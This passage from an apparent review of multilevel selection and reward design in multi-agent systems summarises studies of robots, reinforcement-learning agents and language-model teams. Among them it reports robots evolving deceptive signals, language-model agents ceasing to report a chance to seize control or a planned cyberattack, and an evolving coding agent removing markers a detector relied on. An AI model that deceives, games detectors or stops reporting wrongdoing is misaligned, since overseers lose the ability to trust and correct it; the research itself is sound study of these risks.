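*Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success* (Xie, Yuan and Shou, 2019) examines why with a computer model. In the model, one species releases a by-product that a second species needs. The second species diverts part of its growth into a product that the experimenter wants. Each round, the experimenter divides the most productive communities into new ones. Cells that divert less grow faster, so they spread within every community while it matures.

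A small growth advantage adds up over many cell divisions. Suppose cheats begin as 1 per cent of a community and divide 10 per cent faster than producers. Each time the producers double seven times, the ratio of cheats to producers rises by 62 per cent. After ten such rounds without selection between communities, cheats make up 56 per cent of the cells. Real bacteria behave similarly. Some cells of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* make a sticky polymer that holds them together in a mat. Cells that don't make it arise within the mat, do well at the others' expense, and weaken the mat for all.

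Experimenters can also select a community that was merely lucky. A new community that happens to start with more cells can produce more without having better producers, so its descendants won't necessarily produce more. Xie and colleagues found that selection worked better when the experimenter kept the starting quantity of each species steady, suppressed non-producers, and reproduced some communities besides the best. With such precautions, their model predicted improvement even when making the product slowed the producers' growth.

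For AI teams, the equivalent precautions would be to give every team the same tasks and resources, repeat the tests, and keep each team's membership fixed between comparisons.

### Robots that signalled food

Robots allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can set relatedness and the level of selection independently. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) did this in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*. They put ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot gained points for time at the food and lost points for time at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see.

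A small neural network controlled each robot, and a string of bits called its "genome" set the strengths of the network's connections. The researchers began with random genomes, scored 100 colonies in simulation, and bred the next generation from the winners with some mutation. They repeated this for 500 generations. In some treatments the robots in a colony were clones of one another, and in others they were unrelated. The researchers bred from either the best individual robots or the best colonies. They also ran versions in which the blue lights didn't work.

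| Team-mates | Breeding from the best robots | Breeding from the best colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Signals helped colonies find food | Signals helped colonies find food |
| Unrelated | Signals misled others, and colonies did worse than without lights | Signals helped colonies find food |

Deceptive signalling arose only when team-mates were unrelated and selection was individual. Space at the food was limited, so a robot that drew others there had to compete with them for a place. Robots in this treatment evolved to shine their lights away from the food, yet most populations were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction was left over from the first generations, when robots lit up at random. Robots that had found food stayed there, so the brightest spot in the arena was usually near the food, and following blue light helped other robots find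 it.

"Deceptive" here describes the light's effect, since a network this small has no intention to mislead. The result still resembles the problem of apparent compliance, because once team-mates had come to rely on a signal, selection favoured individuals that produced it when what it had indicated was absent. No human had to specify the deception or reward it directly.

Either filling each colony with clones or selecting whole colonies was enough to keep the robots from misleading each other. In a colony of clones, a robot that misleads nine others lowers the scores of nine copies of its own genome. Ranking the robots individually then does little harm, though a colony's average is a steadier measure of the genome than one robot's score. When the robots were unrelated, the researchers had to breed from whole colonies to prevent deception.

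Some populations of robots lit up at the food and others at the poison. Signalling food worked better, but a population that had settled on signalling poison tended to stay with it, because a robot that changed its signal would have confused colony-mates that still responded to the old one. Group selection can preserve a shared convention even when a better one is possible.

In a follow-up, *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests* (2009), Mitri, Floreano and Keller studied robots that competed for food and were selected individually. The robots' lights at first revealed where the food was, and selection soon favoured robots that concealed it. As the lights became less informative, a robot gained less by concealing the food's location, so the pressure to do so faded. The lights became a much less reliable signal, but they never stopped giving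 information completely.

Floreano and Keller also worked with Markus Waibel to test whether relatedness alone could sustain sharing that lowered the sharer's own score. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011), simulated robots in groups of eight collected food and either kept the reward or shared it with the others. The researchers varied relatedness and the cost of sharing, but always selected on individual scores. Sharing spread when relatedness exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

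### Where individual selection did as well or better

Selecting whole groups is inefficient when group-mates hardly affect one another. *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) compared the same four combinations of team composition and level of selection, using simulated robots that foraged in tasks requiring different amounts of cooperation. Mixed teams with individual selection did best when a robot could do the work alone, while teams of clones selected as teams did best when helping reduced the helper's own fitness.

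One reason is that mixed teams test more genomes. A hundred teams of ten clones test 100 genomes per generation, while a hundred mixed teams of the same size test 1,000. If the robots work independently, scoring them individually also measures each genome's quality separately from that of its team-mates.

Katz and Enfield (1977), in *Response to selection for increased pupa weight in Tribolium castaneum*, bred flour beetles for heavier pupae over 42 generations, using the same number of parents in each of three selection systems. One large population gained more than populations divided into six lines, where selection acted both within and among the lines. Pupa weight probably depends much less on interactions between beetles than population size does, so group selection had less to act on. Dividing the beetles into small lines also increased the risk of losing useful genes by chance.

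In strategic interactions, whether group reward works better than individual reward depends on the payoffs. Ladley, Wilkinson and Young (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Business*, simulated players that each played repeated two-player games against every other member of their group. A string of ones and zeros encoded each player's response to its opponent's recent moves, and an evolutionary algorithm rewarded either the best individuals or the best groups. Group reward did better in many games but not all. It did better when individual and group interests conflicted, and in those games the average individual also earned more, although some members sacrificed their own results for the group. When the best action for each player is also best for the group, individual reward is enough to produce it.

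Griffing (1968), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups II*, analysed what happens when a breeder selects animals in groups of one size and then keeps them in groups of another, and found that neither individual nor group selection could guarantee that the average wouldn't fall. The quail arithmetic shows how this can happen, since the harm a bird does is multiplied by its number of cage-mates. A developer who selects agents in teams of four and deploys them in teams of 64 would have to measure their behaviour again at the larger size.

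## Mixing individual, team and system reward during learning

A developer can also change agents through the rewards they learn from, without copying or deleting any agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high rewards. These rewards can combine the agent's own results with those of its team and the whole system.

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, call this mixture an agent's "credo":

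reward = *ψ* × own reward + *φ* × team average + *ω* × system average.

The weights on individual, team and system reward sum to 1. Radke and colleagues gave all agents the same weights and kept them fixed throughout each run, though a developer could let the reward function evolve.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with teams

In the simpler experiment, 25 agents belong to five teams of five. A program pairs them up, and each agent either cooperates or defects. An agent that cooperates loses *c*, and its partner gains *b*. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get nothing, and a lone cooperator loses 1 while its partner gains 5. The chance that the partner is a team-mate is *ν*, here one in five.

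Under own reward, cooperating always costs the agent 1. Under system reward, it raises the pair's total by 4, or 2 per player, so cooperating pays. Under team reward, the result depends on the partner. Helping a team-mate raises the pair's average by 2, but helping an outsider just costs the team 1. The expected gain is

*ν*(*b* − *c*)/2 − (1 − *ν*)*c* = *ν*(*b* + *c*)/2 − *c*,

which is 0.2 × 3 − 1 = −0.4. Cooperation would pay only if more than one partner in three were a team-mate, so this analysis predicts that agents trained on team reward alone will defect.

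Agents trained on their own reward soon defected against everyone, while those trained on system reward cooperated with everyone. Agents trained on team reward cooperated with their team-mates, and almost all of them also cooperated with outsiders.

The prediction failed partly because the analysis differs from the experiment in two ways. It assumes an agent doesn't know its partner's team, but the learning agents could see it. An agent with that information should cooperate with team-mates and defect against outsiders. The analysis also averages the reward over the two players, while the credo formula averages it over the whole team. Under the credo formula, cooperating changes the team average by (*νb* − *c*)/5. This is zero when *ν* is 0.2, so an agent that couldn't see its partner's team would have no reason to prefer either action.

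Radke and colleagues suggest that agents cooperated with outsiders because team reward varies less and games with team-mates give strong positive feedback for cooperating. Each agent also used one network for all partners, so a habit learned with team-mates could have carried over to games with outsiders, where cooperating lowered the team average by only 0.2. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

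### Correcting the condition for mixed weights

Weighting the three gains and adding them up gives the condition for cooperation to pay under a mixed credo:

*φ*[*ν*(*b* + *c*)/2 − *c*] + *ω*(*b* − *c*)/2 ≥ *ψc*.

The published team term, *φ*[*ν* − 2*c*/(*b* + *c*)], can't be right. Doubling every payoff shouldn't change the agents' choice, but it would double the other two terms and leave this one unchanged. The paper's appendix has the correct expression until its last steps, which multiply the team term by 2 and divide it by *b* + *c* without doing the same to the other terms. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, the published team term is a third of its proper size.

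The error changes some predictions for mixtures but none for pure weightings. Suppose half of an agent's partners are team-mates and its reward is 20 per cent own and 80 per cent team. The published condition predicts defection because 0.13 is less than 0.2, while the corrected one predicts cooperation because 0.4 is greater than 0.2. Radke and colleagues report that agents still cooperated with a 20 per cent own share when *c* was 1.

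Averaging over the whole group changes the picture again, because it dilutes the shared rewards:

| Reward | Gain from cooperating, averaged over the pair | Gain from cooperating, averaged over the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Own | −1 | −1 |
| Team (*ν* = 0.2) | −0.4 | 0 |
| System | +2 | +0.16 |

When an agent's reward is 20 per cent its own and 80 per cent the system's, cooperating loses it 0.2 through its own reward and gains it only 0.128 through the system reward, so it should defect. If the 80 per cent is team reward instead, helping a team-mate brings a net gain of 0.44. This fits the finding that agents with a 20 per cent own share cooperated more when most of the remaining weight was on the team rather than the system. A developer who gives the system reward 80 per cent of the weight may therefore give it much less than 80 per cent of the influence, and the gap widens as the population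 grows.

### Cleaning the river or picking apples

The other experiment used Cleanup, a game in which six agents share a river and an orchard. Here the agents were split into three teams of two. Waste collects in the river, and no apples grow once it covers 40 per cent of the water. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it picks and nothing for cleaning, so each agent does best by picking while others clean. Radke and colleagues tried 21 combinations of weights, with eight random seeds each.

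The table gives the calculated reward an agent receives for each apple under five of these weightings, and the average reward per agent reported in the study.

| Weights | Apple the agent picks | Apple its team-mate picks | Apple another team picks | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own | 1 | 0 | 0 | Lowest of the 21 |
| 100% system | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 230.3 |
| 20% own, 80% system | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 305.5 |
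| 20% own, 80% team | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 40% own, 60% team | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 249.8 |

Pure system reward produced too many cleaners. In a typical run, four agents cleaned and two picked just over 700 apples each. Adding a 20 per cent own share doubled what an agent got for picking an apple itself, and two of the cleaners became pickers. Two cleaners kept the river clean enough for four pickers to collect about 600 apples each. (These counts come from single runs. Four pickers with 600 apples each would give an average of 400 per agent, so other runs probably did less well.)

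When the reward was 20 per cent individual and 80 per cent team, two of the three teams split into one cleaner and one picker, while both members of the third team picked. A cleaner received 0.4 for each apple its team-mate picked, which was enough to keep it cleaning. When the team share fell to 60 per cent, only one team fully divided the work. In another team, the agent that had begun to specialise in cleaning kept leaving the river to pick apples, and the orchard produced less.

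Under pure system reward, the agents failed to learn to split into two cleaners and four pickers, although this would have raised the system average and therefore their own reward. Radke and colleagues think the cleaners already received so much from the pickers that they had little reason to try picking, and that agents find it harder to tell what their own actions achieved when more of them share a reward. They did not test this explanation, for example by keeping pure system reward and giving each agent better information about its contribution.

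The 305.5 is the best of 21 results, so some of its lead could be luck. The general pattern is more reliable, because the next four best weightings all put at least 60 per cent on the team and at most 20 per cent on the agent itself.

The study measured output and equality, not compliance. It calculated equality after the agents had shared their rewards, so a population on pure system reward is perfectly equal by definition, however unevenly its members split the work. Nobody told the agents to clean, but if there had been a rule that everyone must take a turn at the river, the most productive populations would have broken it, since four of their six members did little cleaning. They would have come much closer to following a rule that two agents must always be cleaning.

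### Why agents can be idle on a shared reward

Credit assignment is hard even in a small team, because chance also affects the shared result. Suppose a team succeeds 60 per cent of the time when one member works and 50 per cent of the time when that member idles. The shared reward favours working on average, but the team often succeeds while the member idles, and training then reinforces idling. Telling the two success rates apart with reasonable confidence takes about 200 attempts with the member working and 200 with it idling. If the member's work raised the success rate by only 1 percentage point, as it might in a much larger team, about 20,000 of each would be needed.

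In the public goods game, an agent rewarded individually gets more by free-riding. Under shared reward, an idle agent usually receives less reward than it could, but the signal is too weak to correct its behavior. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this among the field's open problems, noting that silent sub-agents get the same credit as the rest. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports "lazy agents" in both older systems and teams of language models.

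### Difference rewards

A difference reward credits an agent only with the change it makes to the team's result. The reward is the team's actual result minus the result the team would have had if that agent had taken some default action, such as doing nothing.

Suppose six agents work in a simplified orchard. One cleaner allows 6 apples to grow per minute, two or more allow 12, and each picker can collect 3.

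| Arrangement | Apples picked | Each agent's share of the average | Difference reward of a cleaner | Difference reward of a picker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cleaners, 2 pickers | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 cleaners, 3 pickers | 9 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 cleaners, 4 pickers | 12 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Under shared reward, all six agents receive the same amount. When there are four cleaners, one that switches to picking raises its own reward from 1 to 1.5, a change that the other agents' experiments could easily hide. Under difference rewards, the same switch raises its reward from 0 to 3. Once only two cleaners are left, neither gains by switching, because each receives 6 as a cleaner and would receive 0 as a fifth picker. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) states more generally that any action that improves an agent's difference reward also improves the team's reward.

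Choosing the default action can be awkward. A variant called aristocrat utility avoids this choice by subtracting the team's expected result if the agent chose again as it usually does and everyone else's actions stayed the same.

Difference rewards can also mislead when several agents provide more of something than the team needs. If three agents clean the river when any two would be enough, each has a difference reward of 0. If all three responded by leaving the river, no apples would grow. The same problem can arise with rules such as quotas. One agent that exceeds its quota may do no measurable harm, although the resource collapses if many do, so a difference reward would give each agent no credit for complying. A difference reward also gives no credit for following a rule that doesn't affect the team's score.

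In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) tested difference rewards with eight agents fighting a simulated forest fire. The simulator can replay any step without one agent's work while keeping the fire's random spread the same. The "burn score" measures how long the land burned, so lower is better. Over eight seeds, it was 26.6 per cent with shared reward, 20.9 per cent with difference rewards and 24.7 per cent with a local reward that each agent received for treating land at or next to the fire. The local reward also went to agents whose work saved nothing or duplicated a team-mate's.

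Replaying events requires a simulator, and many methods instead train a second network to estimate each agent's contribution. In Moghaddasi's test, this approach did no better than shared reward, with a burn score of 27.0 per cent. Four of these networks predicted the team's result well, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. A developer who checks only whether such a network predicts the team's score could miss this error.

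### Own and shared reward in teams of language models

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four copies of a small language model on two tasks. In one, each agent received a private number, and the team succeeded if any member submitted the complete sorted list. Teams trained on a shared reward succeeded 93 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for teams whose members were each rewarded only for their own list. Sending a number helps only the sender's team-mates, so under individual reward more and more agents waited to read the others' messages before sending their own, and many stopped sending altogether. The prompt explained that agents needed to share their numbers but also allowed them to work alone, so their silence was a failure to cooperate but not clearly a breach of a rule.

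In the other task, agents searched a maze of rooms for an exit, and the two kinds of reward did about equally well. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a conflict of interest, since any agent could find the exit alone and team-mates' reports helped it do so. But the search ended when one agent got out, and individual reward went only to that agent, so telling the others about a dead end could help a rival. These agents had also started from demonstrations in which explorers shared what they found, unlike the agents with private numbers, so their habit of sharing may have persisted through training. With one training run per condition, the study can't establish which explanation is right.

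*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) reports that individual reward also made language models greedier in two-player games. In one game, two agents divide ten coins that are worth 10 each to one agent and 1 each to the other, and the roles change between rounds. If the agent that values the coins more takes them all, the agents average 50 each per round. If both demand everything, they split the coins and average 27.5. Agents trained on their own reward ended at 27.5, while agents trained on the sum of both rewards reached 49.9.

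The agents trained on summed reward did badly against other kinds of agents. Paired with the greedy agents, they earned 17.5 while their partners earned 50.6. They had learned to cooperate unconditionally because they had trained only with partners that shared their goal. Piche and colleagues also tried Advantage Alignment, which encourages an agent to help its partner when recent play has gone well for the agent and to withhold help when it has gone badly. These agents earned 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against greedy ones, who got 30.0. A developer whose agents will meet outsiders may prefer Advantage Alignment, even though agents trained on summed reward score higher with each other.

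Team size affects how well a single shared reward works. In *COSAC*, Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) compared it with a method that credits each agent with its estimated contribution, using simulated teams that act in a fixed order. With two agents, shared reward lost a slightly smaller share of the possible reward during training (0.116 against 0.125), but with ten it lost a larger share (0.125 against 0.102). In a team of four language models writing code, individual credit cut the loss by 61 per cent across ten tasks, but by 24 per cent when one task was excluded. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs, so individual credit mainly made learning faster. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which estimates an agent's contribution by removing it from the team, also reports frequent improvements that vary between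 models and datasets.

These results support part of what Radke and colleagues found: that purely individual reward fails when agents depend on one another, and that a shared signal becomes harder to learn from as the team grows. None of these studies of language models varied the weights on own, team and system reward, so it is unknown whether a 20 per cent weight on own reward would help such teams. Deshmukh and colleagues mixed a reward for individual correctness with one for consensus, but every agent received the same mixture.

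Shared reward can work at a larger scale. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as a whole organisation, in which a chief executive hires up to eight specialists. Every agent learned from one collective reward, with no estimate of each agent's contribution. The average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent over 200 training steps. The researchers needed large batches of data to get a usable signal and doubt that the method alone would work for hundreds of agents.

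They also tested conduct, which the credo study did not. In a public goods game without punishment, contributions peaked at 81 per cent of what agents had at step 100, fell to 31 per cent at step 150 and recovered to about half by the end. In three scenarios of serious wrongdoing, agents almost always refused to take part throughout training, but they became less willing to tell anyone outside the group. When they had a chance to seize control from a human committee, agents reported a concern to an independent inspector in every run at step 50, but in at most 7 per cent of runs from step 100 onwards. Reports about a planned cyberattack fell from 77 per cent of runs to none. In the third scenario, about a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then largely recovered.

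Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but say their experiments don't isolate the cause. Individual reward might have had the same effect, since it wouldn't have rewarded reporting either. To find out whether the level of reward matters, someone would have to train the same model on the same tasks with individual reward and test it in the same scenarios.

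## Population-based training with group fitness for part of the agent

Radke and colleagues had to try 21 combinations of own, team and system reward to find good ones for Cleanup, and those might not suit another game. Population-based training can search for such combinations while the agents are still learning. It also lets a developer split an agent in two and select one part based on the agent's own results and the other based on its group's.

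### Copying strong agents during training

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model's weights.

1. A program starts a population of agents with different settings and trains them all in parallel.
2. From time to time it scores each agent, for instance by its average reward over its last ten games.
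3. An agent in the bottom 20 per cent copies the weights and settings of a random agent in the top 20 per cent.
4. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, so that the copy differs from its parent.
5. The agent goes on training from the copied weights.

In a toy example from the paper, copying lets learners build on progress they couldn't have made alone. Two learners each try to bring a pair of numbers down to zero. Both numbers start at 0.9, and the score is 1.2 minus the sum of their squares. One learner's training signal covers only the first number and the other's only the second, so each gets stuck at about 0.4 on its own. If the weaker learner copies the better one's numbers every four steps and slightly changes its own direction, the population reaches the maximum score of 1.2.

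The score that determines which agents copy which can differ from the training signal. In a translation experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues selected models on BLEU, a measure of translation quality that training usually can't optimize directly. Frank counts methods that combine learning and copying in this way as algorithmic examples of multilevel selection. In the basic version, though, the two levels are learning within an agent and copying between agents, and neither uses a group's score.

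Population-based training is greedy, because agents copy those that are currently ahead. Agents following a rule that lowers their scores at first may therefore copy others before the rule's benefit appears. In tests on Atari games, populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes poorer results, while 20 to 40 agents were enough for consistent gains. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) reduces the greediness by dividing the population into sub-populations that evolve at different frequencies.

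### Inner rewards for Capture the Flag

A year later, DeepMind researchers used the method to train 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in teams of two (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games*). Each player takes 4,500 actions in a five-minute match, so a win or loss at the end is weak evidence of which actions helped. The researchers therefore gave each agent an inner reward function, a table of 13 weights for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. The agent learned from these rewards, and population-based training adjusted the weights. Early in training, the weight for picking up the opponents' flag was large. It later fell, while the penalty for letting opponents capture a flag doubled.

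To compare two agents, the program estimated how likely a team made up only of the first was to beat a team made up only of the second. It based this estimate on matches between mixed teams, assuming that a team's strength is the sum of its members' skills. An agent therefore gained nothing by collecting more points than its team-mate unless this helped the team win. The losing agent copied the winner's policy (the network that chooses actions), inner reward and settings together.

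The trained agents beat strong human players. On average, a team of two agents captured 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans. The match results don't measure whether the agents follow rules, because the game software enforces them. For example, a player can't score while its own team's flag is missing.

### Two parts with separate fitness

In Capture the Flag, team-mates win or lose together. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) applied population-based training to two games in which players' interests conflict. These were the river-cleaning game Cleanup, now with five players, and Harvest, where apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby and don't grow back at all in a patch that players have stripped bare. In both games, a player could also give up 1 point to fine another player 50 points.

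Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and most versions added a reward network, which gave it an inner reward that depended on how all five players were doing. The policy network learned from the sum

own reward + *v*₁ max(0, *a*₁) + *v*₂ max(0, *a*₂),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are each a weighted sum of the five players' recent rewards plus a constant. The whole reward network thus consists of 14 numbers: ten weights on the players' rewards, two constants, and *v*₁ and *v*₂. "Recent" means that past rewards shrink by 2.5 per cent per step, so an apple picked 27 steps ago counts about half as much as one picked now. With suitable numbers, an agent at the river receives an inner reward when others pick apples.

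The population contained 50 policy networks. The program ran 500 games in parallel, drew five players for each, let them play for 1,000 steps, and then drew again. After every game it updated each player's fitness:

new fitness = 0.999 × old fitness + 0.001 × result of the latest game.

The result counted apples and fines but left out the inner reward, because otherwise a reward network could have raised its fitness by giving larger inner rewards. The weight on older results took about 690 games to halve, so one lucky game hardly changed the average. After each change, an agent trained for 4 million steps, or about 4,000 games, before it could evolve again. By then, results from before the change made up less than 2 per cent of its fitness.

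Wang and colleagues compared two ways of selecting the reward network. In the individual version, each agent had its own reward network, which was selected according to that agent's return. In the shared version, reward networks formed a separate population. For each game, the program drew five policy networks and one reward network for all five players to share. It then credited each policy network with its own player's return and the reward network with the total return of all five. Networks competed only within their own population. Mutation could raise or lower a reward network's parameters by 0.1.

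The researchers also varied who played with whom. Under random matchmaking, the program chose players without regard to their conduct. Under assortative matchmaking, it ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and put those of similar rank in the same game. In Cleanup, the ranking depended on how many steps the agent spent cleaning in its last game, and in Harvest, on how far the agent's return fell below the average.

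### What worked

The table gives the total reward of all five players, using the version of the reward network described above.

| Reward network | Matchmaking | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Near 0 | About 400 |
| None | Cooperators together | Near 0 | About 400 |
| One per agent, selected on own return | Random | Near 0 | Moderately above 400 |
| One per agent, selected on own return | Cooperators together | High | High |
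| One for all five players, selected on group return | Random | High | High |

The 400 in Harvest is what five players get if they all pick as fast as they can and destroy the orchard. "High" means roughly equal to the results of an earlier method, in which researchers designed the inner reward by hand so that agents disliked earning more or less than others.

Wang and colleagues also tried reward networks that responded to the rewards players expected in the near future instead of those they had recently received. These networks generally did worse and were less stable, probably because they were of little use until the agents had learned to predict their rewards well.

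In Harvest, agents with individual reward networks fined each other more than agents with a shared one. A fine removes 51 points from the group's total, 50 from the target and 1 from the player who imposes it, so eight fines would cancel out 400 apples. The shared network also produced very equal returns in Harvest. Returns in Cleanup were less equal, even when the total was high, as might be expected in a game where some players can clean while others pick.

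### Why a shared reward network spreads

An individual reward network that makes an agent clean keeps that agent away from the apples and helps the four other players. Under random matchmaking, agents without such a network do better and get copied. As the earlier results on assortment would predict, matching cooperators with each other protects a network that rewards cleaning, because its owner plays with other cleaners. Matchmaking without reward networks didn't help, perhaps because agents still learned that picking apples earns reward and cleaning doesn't, so there were few cooperators to match.

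All five players in a group use the same reward network, so it competes with no other reward network inside the group. The average return of its users is always one fifth of the group's total, so it can score well only if the group does. In the notation used earlier for the public goods game, *F* equals 1 for the reward networks, although the policy networks remain mixed. This resembles filling a robot colony with clones, except that the players share only the 14 numbers in the reward network.

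The experiment can't separate the effect of sharing a network from the effect of scoring it on the group's return, because the shared version did both. A follow-up experiment could give the five players different reward networks and credit each network with the group's total return. Results from the signalling robots suggest that this could work, since breeding from the best colonies prevented deception even among unrelated robots. But it would probably be slower, because a selfish network playing alongside four generous ones would receive the same credit as they did.

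Selection on the policy networks still favours free-riding. A policy that picks apples while others clean gets a higher return, so other agents copy it. Learning probably limits this, because each copy trains for thousands of games on a reward that makes cleaning worthwhile before it can evolve again. If so, the method depends on agents learning much faster than they are copied. Shortening the interval between copies could then let free-riding policies spread despite a good reward network, though Wang and colleagues did not vary the interval.

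They give two further reasons for the method's success. A reward network condenses the group's long-run results into a signal that an agent receives during the game, which makes it easier to learn the value of actions that benefit others later. And because each reward network is paired with many different policies, it can't depend on how any one of them behaves. In Capture the Flag, by contrast, an agent inherited its policy and inner reward together.

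The two games also led to different reward networks. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights, *v*₁ and *v*₂, ended up close to zero, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, and they suggest that agents also needed a way to respond to others taking too much. A developer who wrote one reward function for both games could easily have missed this difference.

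### What the agents had to know

The reward networks received every player's exact reward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents outside a simulation seldom have this information about each other. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) instead have each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then use the same predictor to estimate other agents' rewards from what it observes them doing. In Cleanup, agents using these estimates did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. With a dislike of inequality built in, they did better, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In a version of Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards produced more, but almost all of the extra went to one agent.

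The estimates work best when all agents value the same things, and during training each agent still needs access to the others' observations and actions. Mohamed and colleagues also designed the social part of the reward by hand and used no selection, so it is still unknown whether selection on group return would find a good reward network from estimated rewards.

Assortative matchmaking needs a reliable measure of cooperativeness. The Cleanup measure counted the steps an agent spent cleaning, so an agent might have been able to raise its rank by cleaning water that was already clean. The Harvest measure treated a low return as a sign of restraint, but an agent that was bad at finding apples or had just been fined could also have a low return. These weaknesses did little harm in the experiment, where the program assigned the matches and agents learned only from rewards. They would matter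 more if agents knew how the ranking worked and could gain from ranking higher.

Agents could instead choose their own partners. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) analyses learning agents that follow fixed rules for keeping or leaving a partner. If agents always switch partners or always stay, the population ends up defecting. Two rules that are more selective increase cooperation if the agents differ enough at the start. In two-round games, the benefit of cooperating must also be more than four times the cost. Longer games require a smaller ratio.

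Wang and colleagues point out that their method isn't standard multilevel selection, because the policy networks switched to a different reward network from game to game. Selection on the policy networks also didn't depend on how the group had done. They compare a shared reward network to a cultural norm, which can spread because groups that hold it do well, whether or not particular individuals succeed.

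The comparison is limited because nobody gave the agents a rule. A person can know a norm and decide to break it, whereas the reward network changed what the agents learned to do. The experiment measured cooperation through apples, equality and fines. To measure compliance, the researchers could have stated a rule, such as a limit on each player's harvest, and counted how often agents exceeded it, including in games with an unfamiliar reward network.

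### Population-based training of language models

Developers have only recently begun to apply the method to language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* that it has seen little use in the later stages of training these models. They trained eight copies of a small model in parallel, each learning from its own answers to problems with solutions that a program could check. If a copy in the bottom quarter was slightly behind the best one on a validation test, the training system changed its settings. If it was far behind, the system also replaced its weights with those of a stronger copy.

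On a set of logic puzzles, the eight copies averaged 77.6 per cent, compared with 75.4 for eight that trained separately. The difference was much larger when the researchers started from poor settings, with 76.4 per cent for the copies and 40.9 for those trained separately. Copying weights without changing the settings still gave 70.1 per cent, so most of the recovery came from copying.

When weaker copies take over the leading copy's weights, they also inherit habits that the validation test doesn't measure. If the leading copy has become less willing to refuse harmful requests, for example, the weaker copies will inherit that change too. Xu and colleagues measured only success on tasks. One of their benchmarks includes instruction-following problems, but agents score on those by following the instruction, so they never gain by breaking it.

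*PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) used one population of four "teachers" to write coding problems and another of four "students" to solve them. Each member was a small set of weights added to one shared model. A teacher's reward rose with its student's failure rate, but was zero if the student never succeeded. Every ten steps, the program replaced the lowest-rated member of each population with an altered copy or a blend of stronger ones. The population averaged 27.0 per cent on a test of recent competition programming problems, compared with 17.3 per cent for a single model that set and solved its own problems.

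In PopuLoRA, teachers compete only with teachers and students only with students, just as policy networks and reward networks competed separately in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But PopuLoRA never scores a teacher and student on a joint result. It also builds on Absolute Zero, the self-training method that made every model less safe in Shao and colleagues' tests. Castanyer and colleagues tested their models on code and mathematics, which can't show whether training in a population slows or speeds up this loss of safety.

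### Sharing experience without selecting the group

Group-Evolving Agents (February 2026) selects parents individually and uses the group only to share experience, including each parent's past code changes and its record of a task it failed. Besides the gain on SWE-bench Verified, Weng and colleagues report 88.3 per cent on Polyglot, a test of programming in several languages, against 68.3 for their Darwin Gödel Machine baseline. The best agent combined eight of the nine most useful tools from the run, while the baseline's best agent had five. Agents with bugs planted in their code repaired them in 1.4 rounds on average when paired with a healthy partner, and in 5 when working alone.

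Weng and colleagues also count the earlier agents that contributed to each method's best agent, and find 17 for theirs and 9 for the baseline. This is weaker evidence that sharing helped than the tool counts and the coding scores. A child with access to two parents' experience will have roughly twice as many ancestors as a child with access to one parent's, even if it learned nothing from the second parent.

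The study did not measure rule-following, and it acknowledges that evolution may take agents in directions that people didn't intend. Sharing could make this worse. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments once removed the markers that a detector relied on. If that agent had been a parent in this study, its partner's child would have received the code change as an example of success.

Switching to a group score might not change much as long as each agent solves its coding tasks alone, because the group's score would be the average of the individual scores. But it could affect what agents share. Under individual selection, an agent gets no credit for leaving a clear log that helps its partner's child, whereas a score for the whole group of children would give it some credit.

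### Learning from peers for one's own benefit

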